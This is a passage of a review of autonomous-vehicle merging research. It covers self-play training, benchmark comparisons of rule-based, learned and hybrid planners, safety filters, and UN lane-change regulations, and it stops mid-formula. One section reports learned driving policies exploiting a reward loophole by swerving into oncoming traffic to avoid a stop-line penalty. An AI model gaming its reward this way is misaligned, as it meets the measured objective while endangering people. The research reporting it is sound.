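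The pairs of cars in their example scenes behave sensibly. In two scenes, a merging car and a main-road car reach the merge zone at the same time, and the scenes differ only in the distance between the cars. In the first, the merging car keeps slowing and the main-road car speeds up. In the second, the merging car is a little further ahead. It accelerates, holds its speed briefly while the main-road car slows, and then accelerates again. Nobody programmed a rule for when to switch between yielding and going first. The outcome resembles Siebinga and colleagues' finding that, when two human drivers met at a merge, the car with the larger projected lead usually went first.

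### Closer to a real ramp

Later work has moved towards highways. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains nine cars together in a forced merge, at speeds of up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). One is on the ramp, and the other eight are in the target lane, four ahead of it and four behind. All nine share one network, and an extra input marks whether a car is on the ramp. Each car still controls only its acceleration.

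The end of the lane can enter the rewards directly. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative on-ramp merging, gives a ramp car a penalty that grows as it uses up the lane:

penalty = −exp(−(distance travelled along the ramp − ramp length)² ÷ σ²)

Here σ is a distance that sets how early the penalty starts to matter. With a 150 m ramp and σ set at 50 m, the penalty is about 0.02 after 50 m, 0.37 after 100 m and 1 at the end. The rising penalty pushes the car to accept a tighter gap, much as in the leader-follower planner of Liu and colleagues. How tight a gap it accepts depends on the size of the collision penalty, which the designer also chooses.

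Skills learned elsewhere seem to carry over only partly. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a learned policy that was trained only at intersections and then used for highway merging without retraining. The policy works with a conventional planner that calculates the path. At the hardest level, the two systems that included the conventional planner succeeded in 83.3% and 87.8% of 1,000 merges each. The researchers think the speed adjustments the policy learned at intersections could make it harder to find the best moment to merge.

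### Self-play at scale

At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took the idea of learners as traffic much further in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In self-play, copies of one network control every car, so the traffic improves along with the learner. Their simulator, GigaFlow, covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, for less than $8,000. By comparison, IDAS trained on about 105,000 km in total, assuming each learner drove 250 m per episode.

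GigaFlow uses no human driving data or scripted scenes. Cars earn rewards for reaching their destinations and staying in lane, and are penalized for collisions, running red lights and rough driving. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random from car to car, so some cars drive cautiously and a few drive against traffic. As in IDAS, no car can see another's settings.

To see when merging appeared, the researchers blocked several highway lanes with an obstacle, so that all the traffic had to squeeze into one:

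| Training so far, in simulated steps | Result at the bottleneck |
| --- | --- |
| 100 million | cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get past |
| 5 billion | some merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion (about 3 million km) | cars in the left lane get through sometimes |
| 100 billion (about 90 million km) | all the cars get through reliably |

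This is good evidence that cars can learn to take turns at a forced merge without anyone writing a rule for it. The skill came late, since the cars learned to avoid collisions long before they could merge from the far lane.

As with IDAS, though, every car at the bottleneck ran the same network. So did every car in the test with the most striking result, an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, for which the researchers set all the cars to give priority to safety. That distance took 17.5 years of simulated driving, so the cars averaged about 20 km/h. They were in city traffic, where there is far more time to resolve a conflict between cars than at 120 km/h.

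The same network also drove among cars it had not trained with, which ran versions of the Intelligent Driver Model. In 44,097 short scenes from real traffic, including merges and many other situations, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged only five to be avoidable and its own fault. The network therefore doesn't depend entirely on driving among copies of itself, though cars that follow a formula are still easier to deal with than people.

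### When the other drivers are strangers

Cars that train only with each other can avoid crashes by settling on either equilibrium of the merging game: the ego car goes first, or the other driver does. If they learn that highway cars always make room, they will merge confidently even in front of a human driver who has right of way and doesn't intend to yield.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found something close to this when they tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line, timed so that the cars would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases, where a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. When the researchers hid the line from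 the cars, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, partly because no reward depended on priority.

Their networks were about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and did much worse on standard tests, so larger ones might do better. But any driver is affected by whether the other one cooperates. In training, each car had a random weight between 0 and 1 on avoiding collisions. About 19% of pairs would include at least one car with a weight below 0.1, and those pairs had 49% of the collisions. How cautious the other driver was made little difference.

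Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured the cost of unfamiliar partners directly. They trained one network by self-play alone, with a reward only for reaching the destination safely. For others, they first trained a small model to imitate human drivers, and then penalized the self-play network for straying too far from it. They tested each network on 10,000 scenes, among its own copies and among recorded human traffic:

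| Training | Collisions among its own copies | Collisions in human traffic | Of these, the network's fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play and 3 hours of human driving | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The network trained by self-play alone, without human data, drove fast, went through narrow gaps and swerved around the recorded cars. Its runs lasted 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds with human data. The networks with human data kept more distance, cut in less and yielded more at intersections. Their collisions were less severe, with 2% involving a change in speed above 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

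Familiar traffic also helps a network trained on human driving. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained a network against recorded human traffic only, it caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of those scenes, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when the other cars were copies of itself. As in the earlier replay tests, the recorded drivers couldn't make room for the network. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate for the networks trained with human data rose to 2.1 to 2.8%. Some of those collisions happened after a recorded car cut in abruptly, leaving almost no way to avoid a crash.

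*SPACeR* (2025) describes a similar remedy that uses a much larger model of human driving. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) instead trains many kinds of drivers on synthetic highway scenes. Without retraining, these drivers produced traffic closer to recorded highway driving than earlier self-play or classical models did. The method is meant for simulating traffic, so it could provide better training partners.

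A planner can score well in testing and still have this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), which includes on-ramp merging, uses the same three driving styles for the surrounding cars in training and in testing. Doing badly with a fourth kind of driver would not lower a planner's score in this test.

### Models that drive from camera images

The networks described so far receive exact positions and speeds from the simulator. An end-to-end model uses one network for both perception and planning, turning camera images into a path. Such models mostly learn by imitating recorded human driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play to these models, using a simulator fast enough to draw what each car's cameras would see.

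Some of the newest models also produce a reason for each decision. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a report from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, describes a model that links "key factors", such as a van cutting in, to named decisions. These include sideways decisions such as "merge/split" and "lane change", and speed decisions such as "gap search", "yield" and "proceed with priority". For harder decisions, the model can first identify the factors, then propose several paths, predict what the cameras would see after each one, and score the results.

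On 1,000 selected moments of driving, the model's speed decision matched the human label 81.5% of the time and its sideways decision 72.1%. A merge requires both decisions to be right. From these figures, both were right in between 54% and 72% of the moments, depending on how often the two errors occurred together. The moments cover all kinds of driving, so the model could do better or worse at merges.

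In the test closest to a forced merge, the model has to change lanes early for roadwork. The 200 clips pair scenes where roadwork blocks the lane with similar-looking ones where it doesn't. A version without the causal step often changed lanes only when it was close to the cones, and it passed 60.5% of the clips, compared with 84.5% for the version with the step. This suggests that working out why a lane is closing helps a car start its merge sooner, when it has more gaps to choose from. But the clips are recordings, so no other driver had to respond to the lane change.

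In 1,607 simulated drives, the largest version of Xiaomi's model came too close to another road user through its own fault in 5.4% of runs and left the road in 9.8%. The rates for Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super, which is almost four times as large, were 5.7% and 10.3%. Xiaomi also ran its model in a real car, where it could make ten decisions a second.

The model plans 6.4 seconds ahead but learns to predict the consequences of a path only up to 3 seconds ahead, which could be too short for a ramp. In the ramp example, a lane change takes all 3 seconds, and a following driver who holds speed reaches the ego car 1.8 seconds later. The model also learns these consequences from paths that somebody drove. Since people mostly merge in front of drivers who will let them in, its predictions could be biased towards other drivers yielding, like other ego-conditioned predictions.

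### Changing the strategy with words

Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use a language model in a more limited way. A conventional planner drives the car, choosing paths by their total penalty as Mustafa and colleagues' planner does. The language model (GPT-4o-mini, from 2024) rates the importance of each penalty from 1 to 10, based on a description of the scene or a request from the passenger. It then generates a plain-language explanation of the change, and the passenger can accept or correct the change before it takes effect.

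The requests made little difference when the car merged into the next lane in slow traffic. The merge took 10.0 seconds after "I am running super late, be super fast" and 10.4 seconds after "Be conservative". The car averaged 3.1 to 3.5 m/s throughout, because the surrounding traffic determined when there was room.

A ramp merge produced a clearer result. The ego car had to yield to a driver who wouldn't cooperate and then speed up to join the traffic. The researchers tried two descriptions of the situation. The first put safety ahead of progress, and the second stated that the car had safely joined the lane and the road ahead was clear. After scaling, they led to these weights:

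| Description | Weight on collision risk | Weight on keeping up speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety comes first | 150 | 1.2 | yielded safely, but was slow to regain speed |
| Already merged, road clear | 100 | 3.1 | collided |
| First one, then the other after merging | 150, then 100 | 1.2, then 3.1 | yielded, merged and accelerated |

The second description was false when the merge began, and the language model had no way to check it. The planner adds a large fixed penalty to any path with a predicted collision risk above 5%, which the language model can't change, but this didn't prevent the crash. Switching strategies halfway works well if the switch comes at the right time, so the car's safety depends on whatever decides that the merge is complete. In this experiment, that could be a person or a separate program that classifies the scene.

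### Looking inside a learned strategy

When Stanford's Junior pulled out too close to another robot, its engineers could trace the decision to a few distances and change them. GigaFlow's network has about six million adjustable numbers, and none of them specifies the smallest gap it will accept. An engineer could estimate that gap by running the same merge many times and moving the following car a little closer each time. But the gap may change with the car's speed, the length of lane remaining, the vehicle ahead and whatever else the network responds to. Testing every combination of ten values for each of six such quantities would take a million merges.

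Researchers can still find out which parts of a scene affect the network's choice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed one vehicle at a time and measured how much the choice changed. They also placed the car at every point along a stretch of road and mapped where the critic predicted trouble. The danger zone around a moving vehicle shifted as expected when the car's speed changed. Tests like these can reveal that a network relies on the wrong thing, but they don't produce a rule that an engineer could check or correct.

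Some faults are found only when someone watches the driving. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations and found that in about 16% of them, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The car was penalized only for crossing that line, which covered only its own side of the road. A merging reward could have a similar loophole. For example, a penalty for merging late might teach a car to cut in early and force other drivers to brake.

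Anyone can read an explanation in words, but it may not show what caused the car's decision. In 298 difficult scenes, human judges accepted 84.2% of the explanations from Xiaomi's model, against 78.5% for Alpamayo 2 Super. The judges checked whether an explanation fitted the scene and the decision, not whether it caused the decision. In easy cases, Xiaomi's model skips the causal step and just proposes and scores paths. Its developers acknowledge that they still need to change individual factors in a scene and see whether the driving changes appropriately. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues likewise note that explanations from language models may not be faithful, and say that their method doesn't solve this.

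Developers can also add a fixed check after the learned part. The truck developer PlusAI (2026) says it trains its system by self-play, but that a separate safety layer screens the candidate paths for collisions and other basic limits before the truck follows one. Engineers can read and test such a layer like any other rule. It can stop a merge that is too close, but as Xiaomi's developers point out about their own checks, it can't add a move the model never proposed. If every candidate path has the car wait, it will wait even when the following driver has already made room.

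## Do adaptive strategies do better than fixed rules?

Most comparisons so far come from the researchers who designed the winning planner. They also chose the rival planners, the simulated drivers and the performance measures, and any of these choices can determine which planner wins.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test compares adaptive strategies with a good fixed rule. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) describes learned lane-change policies that beat a planner using the fixed rules IDM and MOBIL in calm to congested traffic. But the researchers call that baseline conservative, and a conservative planner is easy to beat on speed. Tuning the baseline might have closed part of the gap.

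A fair comparison of adaptive and rule-based planners should use simulated drivers that are unfamiliar to both. Nearly all recorded driving is uneventful, and *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) points out that planners trained on it remain brittle when another car cuts in aggressively. Rule-based planners can instead benefit from familiar traffic. In the nuPlan simulator, the other cars follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the simulator, warns that this may unfairly help a planner based on the same formula.

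The other drivers in a test also have to react to the self-driving car. Recorded drivers can't yield to it, so a replay can show a crash after a reasonable assertive move.

A comparison needs to measure more than success rate and speed, because a planner can improve both by pushing in and making the driver behind brake hard. Ideally, it would also use a score that neither planner is designed to maximize, unlike the IDAS tests. None of the comparisons below meets all these conditions.

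### How a rule-based planner won in 2023

nuPlan draws on 1,300 hours of real driving. Each test places the ego car in a 15-second scene and lets the planner drive, which engineers call a closed-loop test. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or, in the reactive version, follow IDM. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, time to collision, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. Causing a collision usually sets it to zero. No part of the score measures how hard the other drivers had to brake.

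*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested several planners on 1,118 of these scenes. The paper's own planner, PDM-Closed, has no learned parts. It generates 15 candidate paths along its lane by combining five IDM target speeds with three sideways positions. It assumes that every other vehicle will hold its speed, simulates four seconds of each candidate and picks the one with the best score. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes.

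| Planner | Reactive traffic | Recorded traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 |
| IDM alone | 77 | 76 |
| Best learned planner | 72 | 73 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 80 | 94 |

A version of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, ahead of entries from 24 other teams. The learned component changed only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car never used that part, so it drove as it would have under the rules alone. The component was added for another part of the contest, which compared each planned path with the human driver's. Several learned planners did well on that comparison but scored only 50 to 59 in simulated driving.

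PDM-Closed scores 15 points higher than IDM alone, although both use the same car-following formula. A new planner could therefore score ten points above IDM and still be five points below PDM-Closed.

This result is limited evidence about merging. PDM-Closed chooses its path with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own, and speeds in nuPlan reach only about 15 m/s (54 km/h). PDM-Closed also never changes lanes. Dauner and colleagues found that attempted lane changes often ended in a collision while the car was between lanes.

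### The scores in 2026

Learned planners have improved since then, but hybrids, which combine learned and rule-based parts, now score highest. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid that takes one path from PDM-Closed and another from a version of the learned planner FlowDrive with added rules, then follows the better of the two. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) describes a purely learned planner that improves on Diffusion Planner, which generates paths by removing noise from random ones.

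Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, went the other way and built sixteen planners from textbook methods. The best on nuPlan was a lattice planner. It generates many paths that differ in sideways position, duration and final speed, and picks the cheapest one that avoids a collision. These are the scores in reactive traffic:

| Planner | Type | 1,118 ordinary scenes | Hard scenes |
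| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's lattice planner | rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82.4 | 69.2 |
| ExecDiffuser | learned | 87.1 | 74.6 |
| GigaFlow | learned by self-play | 93.8 | not reported |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | hybrid | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| Mosaic | hybrid | 94.2 | not reported |

On the ordinary scenes, Mosaic scores about two points higher than PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from 2023, and GigaFlow also beats it. The two planners that learned from recorded driving still score five to ten points lower than PDM-Closed unless they are combined with rules.

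PDM-Closed looks worse on the hard scenes partly because, according to Look, researchers picked scenes that it handles poorly. The lattice planner doesn't have this disadvantage, and it scores ten points higher than Diffusion Planner.

*ExecDiffuser* reports an average score of 85.6 for its planner across six nuPlan settings, against 84.5 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. But its planner scores lower than PDM-Closed in the two settings shown in the table, so its lead comes from the other four. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports the best result among learned planners in five of the six settings, which doesn't show whether its planner would beat a good fixed rule.

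nuPlan also gives every planner the exact positions of the other cars, which might favour rules. Look tested this in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images. The textbook planners had to rely on the imperfect perception of UniAD, a learned driving model, and replaced only the part that plans the path. Nine of the sixteen did better than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. The gains were largest with standing and oncoming cars, and there was no gain against cars that steered at the ego car.

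Picking the best of sixteen planners after the test somewhat exaggerates that planner's advantage. But a second planner gained almost as much, and Look hadn't tuned any of them for this simulator. One newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenes, so the textbook planners didn't beat every learned system.

### Different drivers, different winner

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, kept nuPlan's scenes but replaced the IDM drivers with ones that a neural network controls. Unlike IDM drivers, the new ones can also move sideways, yield and cut in. On the hard scenes, the ranking reversed:

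| Planner | IDM drivers | Learned drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed still led, by 90.6 to 88.5.

The new drivers are more realistic by several measures, including times to collision that are much closer to those in real traffic. But the recorded human path also scores 17 points higher among them, which suggests that they stay close to what the original drivers did. This probably helps planners that learned to imitate recorded driving, much as IDM traffic helps planners based on IDM. An independent set of drivers could produce a third ranking.

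### Scenes that require a lane change

One of nuPlan's 14 scene types is "changing lane". When Le Large and colleagues gave PDM-Closed and FlowDrive the same safety check, PDM-Closed, which never changes lanes, scored highest on this type, with 94.3 against 92.8 for Mosaic and 91.3 for FlowDrive. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that this can happen because the human drivers in nuPlan's recordings changed lanes when the route didn't require it.

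They therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes, 30 of which have a destination that the car can reach only by changing lanes. Some drivers in the target lane brake as soon as the ego car enters it. Assertive ones react only once it is fully in the lane. In the table, the first three planners come from Hallgarten and colleagues' tests and the last two from Le Large and colleagues':

| Planner | Light traffic | Medium | Dense | Reached the goal lane | No collision |
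| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 62 | 62 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM with MOBIL | 71 | 21 | 70 | 52% | 80% |
| Language model choosing the manoeuvre, PDM-Closed driving | 81 | 48 | 80 | 43% | 87% |
| FlowDrive with rules | 68 | 41 | 39 | not reported | not reported |
| Mosaic | 65 | 62 | 63 | not reported | not reported |

A car can score 62 by staying in its lane. Mosaic's scores in medium and dense traffic are so close to this that it may often have done the same. Mosaic averages 63 across the three traffic densities, less than two points ahead of PDM-Closed. The language-model hybrid from 2024 averages 70, but Mosaic is slightly ahead over all 80 scenes (54 to 53), partly because it does better in scenes with crashed cars and pedestrians.

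MOBIL, a fixed rule, reached the goal lane more often than any other planner in the 2024 tests, including the learned ones, but it also collided in one scene out of five. Some of these collisions happened because the car swayed while settling into the new lane, and others because MOBIL wrongly predicted that a driver behind would brake. MOBIL did well when the surrounding drivers were conservative, but its weakness is that it gives every driver the same settings. Estimating each driver's type could help, but none of the planners in the table does this.

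### Choosing when to merge on a freeway

*Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (July 2025) uses numerical simulation to study merging from an on-ramp. The freeway traffic moves at 105 km/h, and the merging car enters a 150 m acceleration lane at no more than 56 km/h. The planner can take an acceptable gap or keep accelerating. It works backwards from the end of the lane to determine whether merging at each point would carry a lower combined penalty for traffic delay and crash risk than waiting.

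Waiting helps because a slow merge holds up everyone behind. The researchers derive a formula for the loss:

share of freeway capacity lost = ramp cars per second × (freeway speed − merging speed)² ÷ (2 × acceleration × freeway speed)

With the study's 240 ramp cars an hour, accelerating at 2 m/s², merging at 56 km/h costs about 11% of capacity. Merging at 80 km/h costs about 3%. But a faster car also needs a longer gap in this model, and if it waits too long it may have to merge without one. The researchers compared their planner with two fixed rules in 1,000 runs:

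| Strategy | Traffic delay (vehicle-seconds) | Crash-risk index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized timing | 120 | 5.35 |
| Take the first acceptable gap | 141 | 6.62 |
| Merge only at the end of the lane | 131 | 5.77 |

Optimized timing reduced delay by 15% compared with merging early and by 8% compared with merging late. It reduced the crash-risk index by 19% and 7%, respectively. The index is based on how sharply the affected cars would have to brake, so it reflects the burden on other drivers but doesn't count crashes. Unlike the fixed rules, the planner minimizes the two quantities that the table reports.

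The rules may have been weak, too. The researchers had to rebuild both from published descriptions because the code wasn't available. With the study's settings, an acceptable gap is about 9 seconds long at 56 km/h and 11 seconds at 105 km/h. In the simulated traffic, only about 3% of gaps are that long at the lower speed and 1.4% at the higher speed. A rule that accepted shorter gaps would find one much sooner, and might do better or worse.

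The advantage also depends on traffic and the length of the acceleration lane. In light traffic, when the only goal was to reduce delay, the best plan was to take the first acceptable gap. On longer acceleration lanes, optimized timing was hardly safer than merging at the end, since a car can reach freeway speed before the lane ends. The planner adapts to the traffic but not to individual drivers, because it doesn't estimate driver types.

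### What a clean record proves

Many of these tests are small. If a planner crashes in a share p of its merges, the chance of completing n merges without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Merges without a collision | Crash rate could still be as high as |
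| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The planner of Mustafa and colleagues completed 20 runs on the on-ramp without a crash, and IDAS completed 100. Li and colleagues had 200 runs without a crash, but only 50 of them involved drivers who were never willing to yield, so the upper limit on the crash rate for that case is 5.8%. Even a rate of 0.3% would be far too high on the road, because someone who merges twice every working day would crash about once every eight months.

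The formula also assumes that the merges are independent and that the test resembles real traffic. Running one simulated scene 1,000 times with tiny variations gives little evidence about other scenes.

Small samples can also distort comparisons. interPlan has ten scenes for each traffic density, so a single collision can lower a planner's score by up to ten points. MOBIL scored 71 in low traffic, 21 in medium and 70 in high, and the drop probably has more to do with a few collisions than with density.

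### Time saved and crashes avoided

Adaptive planners save time fairly consistently. IDAS, the optimized merge timing and all four of Mustafa and colleagues' ego-conditioned planners did so. Most of the gain should come in dense traffic, where the ego car needs others to make room, because adaptation can improve little when a gap already exists.

The merge rate usually improves as well, for the same reason, but the evidence comes mostly from the planners' developers. On interPlan, MOBIL reached the goal lane more often than the learned planners. This comparison doesn't test adaptation directly, because those planners were trained mainly on ordinary driving, with few difficult lane changes.

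The effect of adapting on crashes is much less clear. Three of Mustafa and colleagues' four adaptive planners crashed more often than the planner that ignored its effect on others. Among the learned planners on interPlan, one avoided collisions in 93% of the lane-change scenes and another in only 43%, while the rule-based MOBIL avoided them in 80%. Crash rates therefore seem to depend more on the particular planner, and on how heavily it relies on its predictions, than on whether it adapts.

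### Why hybrids are common

A safety filter under an adaptive planner addresses the part that is least certain. Mosaic shows how. Before it compares the two proposed paths, the filter rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds if the other vehicles held their speed. If it rejects both, the car brakes at 8 m/s². Le Large and colleagues tested each part separately on nuPlan's 1,118 reactive scenes:

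| Version | Collisions it caused | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both planners, no filter | 40 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the filter | 17 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive with the filter | 15 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the filter | 16 | 94.2 |

The filter reduced collisions from 40 to 16. Combining the planners didn't reduce them further, and the researchers treat the differences between 15, 16 and 17 collisions as noise. The combination did improve the score. With two proposals to choose from, the car also rarely has to brake as a last resort, because both failed the check in only 0.12% of time steps.

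The researchers examined the 16 remaining collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them, in some cases because the scene began just before an inevitable crash. In two others, the simulator assigned fault to the wrong car. The researchers attribute the last four to the assumption of constant speed and to errors in the recorded positions. With so few real failures left, nuPlan is hardly useful any more for comparing the safety of good planners.

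The filter also keeps some of the advantages of rules. An engineer can trace each rejected path to the planner that proposed it and the predicted collision that ruled it out, even if a neural network produced the path. The same filter can also be reused with a different planner.

But a filter that works in city traffic may not suit a ramp. In the ramp example, contact is 4.8 seconds away when the ego car starts to move over. A check that looks two seconds ahead would allow the merge to start and reject it only about 2.8 seconds later, when the lane change is nearly complete and braking would worsen the conflict with the car behind.

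A filter that checks five seconds ahead would reject the merge at the start, even if the other driver were about to brake gently, because it assumes that everyone keeps a constant speed. The longer the filter looks ahead, the less the car can use what its planner has learned about the other driver.

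## How much room must a merging car leave?

A safety filter must set a minimum distance to the following driver at the moment the ego car crosses into the lane. That minimum depends on an assumption about the driver. If a rule sets the distance so that the driver never has to brake harder than 3 m/s², the planner cannot choose a merge that requires harder braking, even if its estimate of the driver type suggests that this driver would tolerate it. A rule that permits harder braking lets the car take smaller gaps, so whoever writes the rule decides how assertive the car can be.

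### The formula for assisted lane changes

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including systems that change lanes when the driver switches on the indicator and keeps hold of the wheel. The United Nations (2019) text forbids the system to start crossing if an approaching car is closer than this:

required distance = (v_rear − v_ego) × 0.4 s + (v_rear − v_ego)² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) + v_ego × 1 s

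The first term is how much the gap shrinks in the 0.4 seconds before the following driver starts to brake. The second is how much it shrinks while the driver brakes at 3 m/s² to match the ego car's speed. The third is the gap that must remain afterward, which is the distance the ego car travels in one second.

On the example ramp, with the ego car at 25 m/s and the following driver at 33.3 m/s, the terms are 3.3 + 11.6 + 25 = 39.9 m. The gap is 40 m, so the merge passes by about 10 cm. Changing only the permitted braking gives these distances:

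| Braking the ego car may impose | Required distance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 m/s² | 63 m |
| 2 m/s² | 46 m |
| 3 m/s² (Regulation 79) | 39.9 m |
| 4 m/s² | 37 m |
| 6 m/s² | 34 m |

Doubling the braking limit from 3 to 6 m/s² shortens the required distance by only 6 m, because 25 m of that distance is the gap that remains after braking. The limit matters more when the ego car is much slower than the car behind. If the ego car has already yielded once and slowed to 17 m/s, the next driver has to be 68 m back.

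Waiting doesn't help in this example. If the ego car stays on the ramp and accelerates at 2 m/s², after two seconds it is doing 29 m/s with 27 m behind it, and the formula requires 34 m. Once it has matched the traffic's speed, it has 23 m behind it and needs 33 m. The merge meets the requirement only at the very start, even though ramps are meant to let cars match the traffic's speed before merging.

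The regulation also requires the car to start crossing between 3 and 5 seconds after the driver signals. If the driver signals when the gap is 40 m and the following car holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 15 m after 3 seconds, the earliest the car may start crossing. To have 39.9 m left by then, the driver has to signal when the gap is about 65 m.

A car also can't assume that a lane is empty beyond the range of its sensors. The regulation requires sensors that reach at least 55 m behind the car, and it assumes that another car may be approaching from just beyond their range at 130 km/h. A car with the minimum range therefore can't change lanes below about 85 km/h, unless it has detected a vehicle within that range and the distance to that vehicle passes the test.

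A supplement in force since January 2022 added a tolerance to the test, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. A difference as small as 39.9 m against 40 m therefore matters less than it did. An earlier proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), would have gone further by letting each manufacturer use its own formula as long as the safety principle stayed the same. Its stated reason was that the formula ignores how the vehicles' speeds change during the manoeuvre and so requires gaps that aren't usually available in some traffic.

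### The rules for more automated cars

Two newer regulations cover systems that do more of the driving. Regulation 157 applies when the car drives itself on motorways and a person has to be ready to take over. At first it allowed driving only in one lane at up to 60 km/h. The current version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Regulation 171 applies to driver assistance, where the person supervises throughout.

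Both keep the core of the older formula, with braking of at most 3 m/s² and one second of distance left over. They differ in what the car must know before it moves:

| | Regulation 79 | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay before the following driver brakes | 0.4 s | 0.4 s, or 1.4 s without a clear view | 0.4 s, or 1.4 s without a clear view |
| Required distance in the ramp example | 39.9 m | 39.9 or 48.2 m | 39.9 or 48.2 m |
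| Assumed speed of a car too far back to detect | 130 km/h | speed limit + 30 km/h, at most 160 km/h | speed limit, at most 130 km/h |
| Rearward range needed at 90 km/h on a 130 km/h road | 55 m | 96 m | 50 m |
| Time between signalling and crossing | 3 to 5 s | set by national rules | normally at least 3 s, over 7 s only if national rules allow |

A clear view means that the car has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least one second while drifting towards the line. Without a clear view, the longer delay adds 8.3 m in the ramp example and the merge fails. The rearward ranges differ because a car driving itself has to allow for somebody doing 160 km/h on a road with a limit of 130, whereas the driver supervising an assisted car can also look in the mirror.

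Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), manufacturers should aim for lane changes that don't make an approaching vehicle slow at all, especially when there is no urgency. If traffic makes it necessary, the car changing lanes may make that vehicle brake at up to 3 m/s². For an ordinary lane change, this limit stays the same however little lane is left, whereas the leader-follower planner of Liu and colleagues takes more risk as the lane runs out. A car that is bringing itself to a safe stop after its driver has failed to respond has a looser limit, and should aim to make the approaching vehicle brake at no more than 3.7 m/s². If that car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, a half-second gap is enough.

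The slip-road clause in Regulation 171 (2024 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) requires a system to aim to detect when its lane is merging into another. The system must also be designed to control the car safely, taking neighbouring traffic into account. The clause sets no distance of its own, but a system that merges by changing lanes must meet the ordinary lane-change conditions.

Regulators are still changing Regulations 157 and 171. In 2025 they adopted a supplement to Regulation 157 that allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the system can judge the speed of cars approaching from behind and cope with it (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025). An April 2026 proposal for Regulation 171 would allow alternative strategies for lane changes at lower speeds (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). If regulators adopt it, a single formula may no longer cover slow traffic, where gaps are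 shortest.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed a stricter way to calculate the distance. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas. Its rules include "Do not cut-in recklessly" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a paper that expresses RSS in formal logic, describes the model as drawing a line between assertive driving, which society accepts, and aggressive driving, which it doesn't.

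The minimum distance between a rear car and the car in front of it is:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_rear) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_front)

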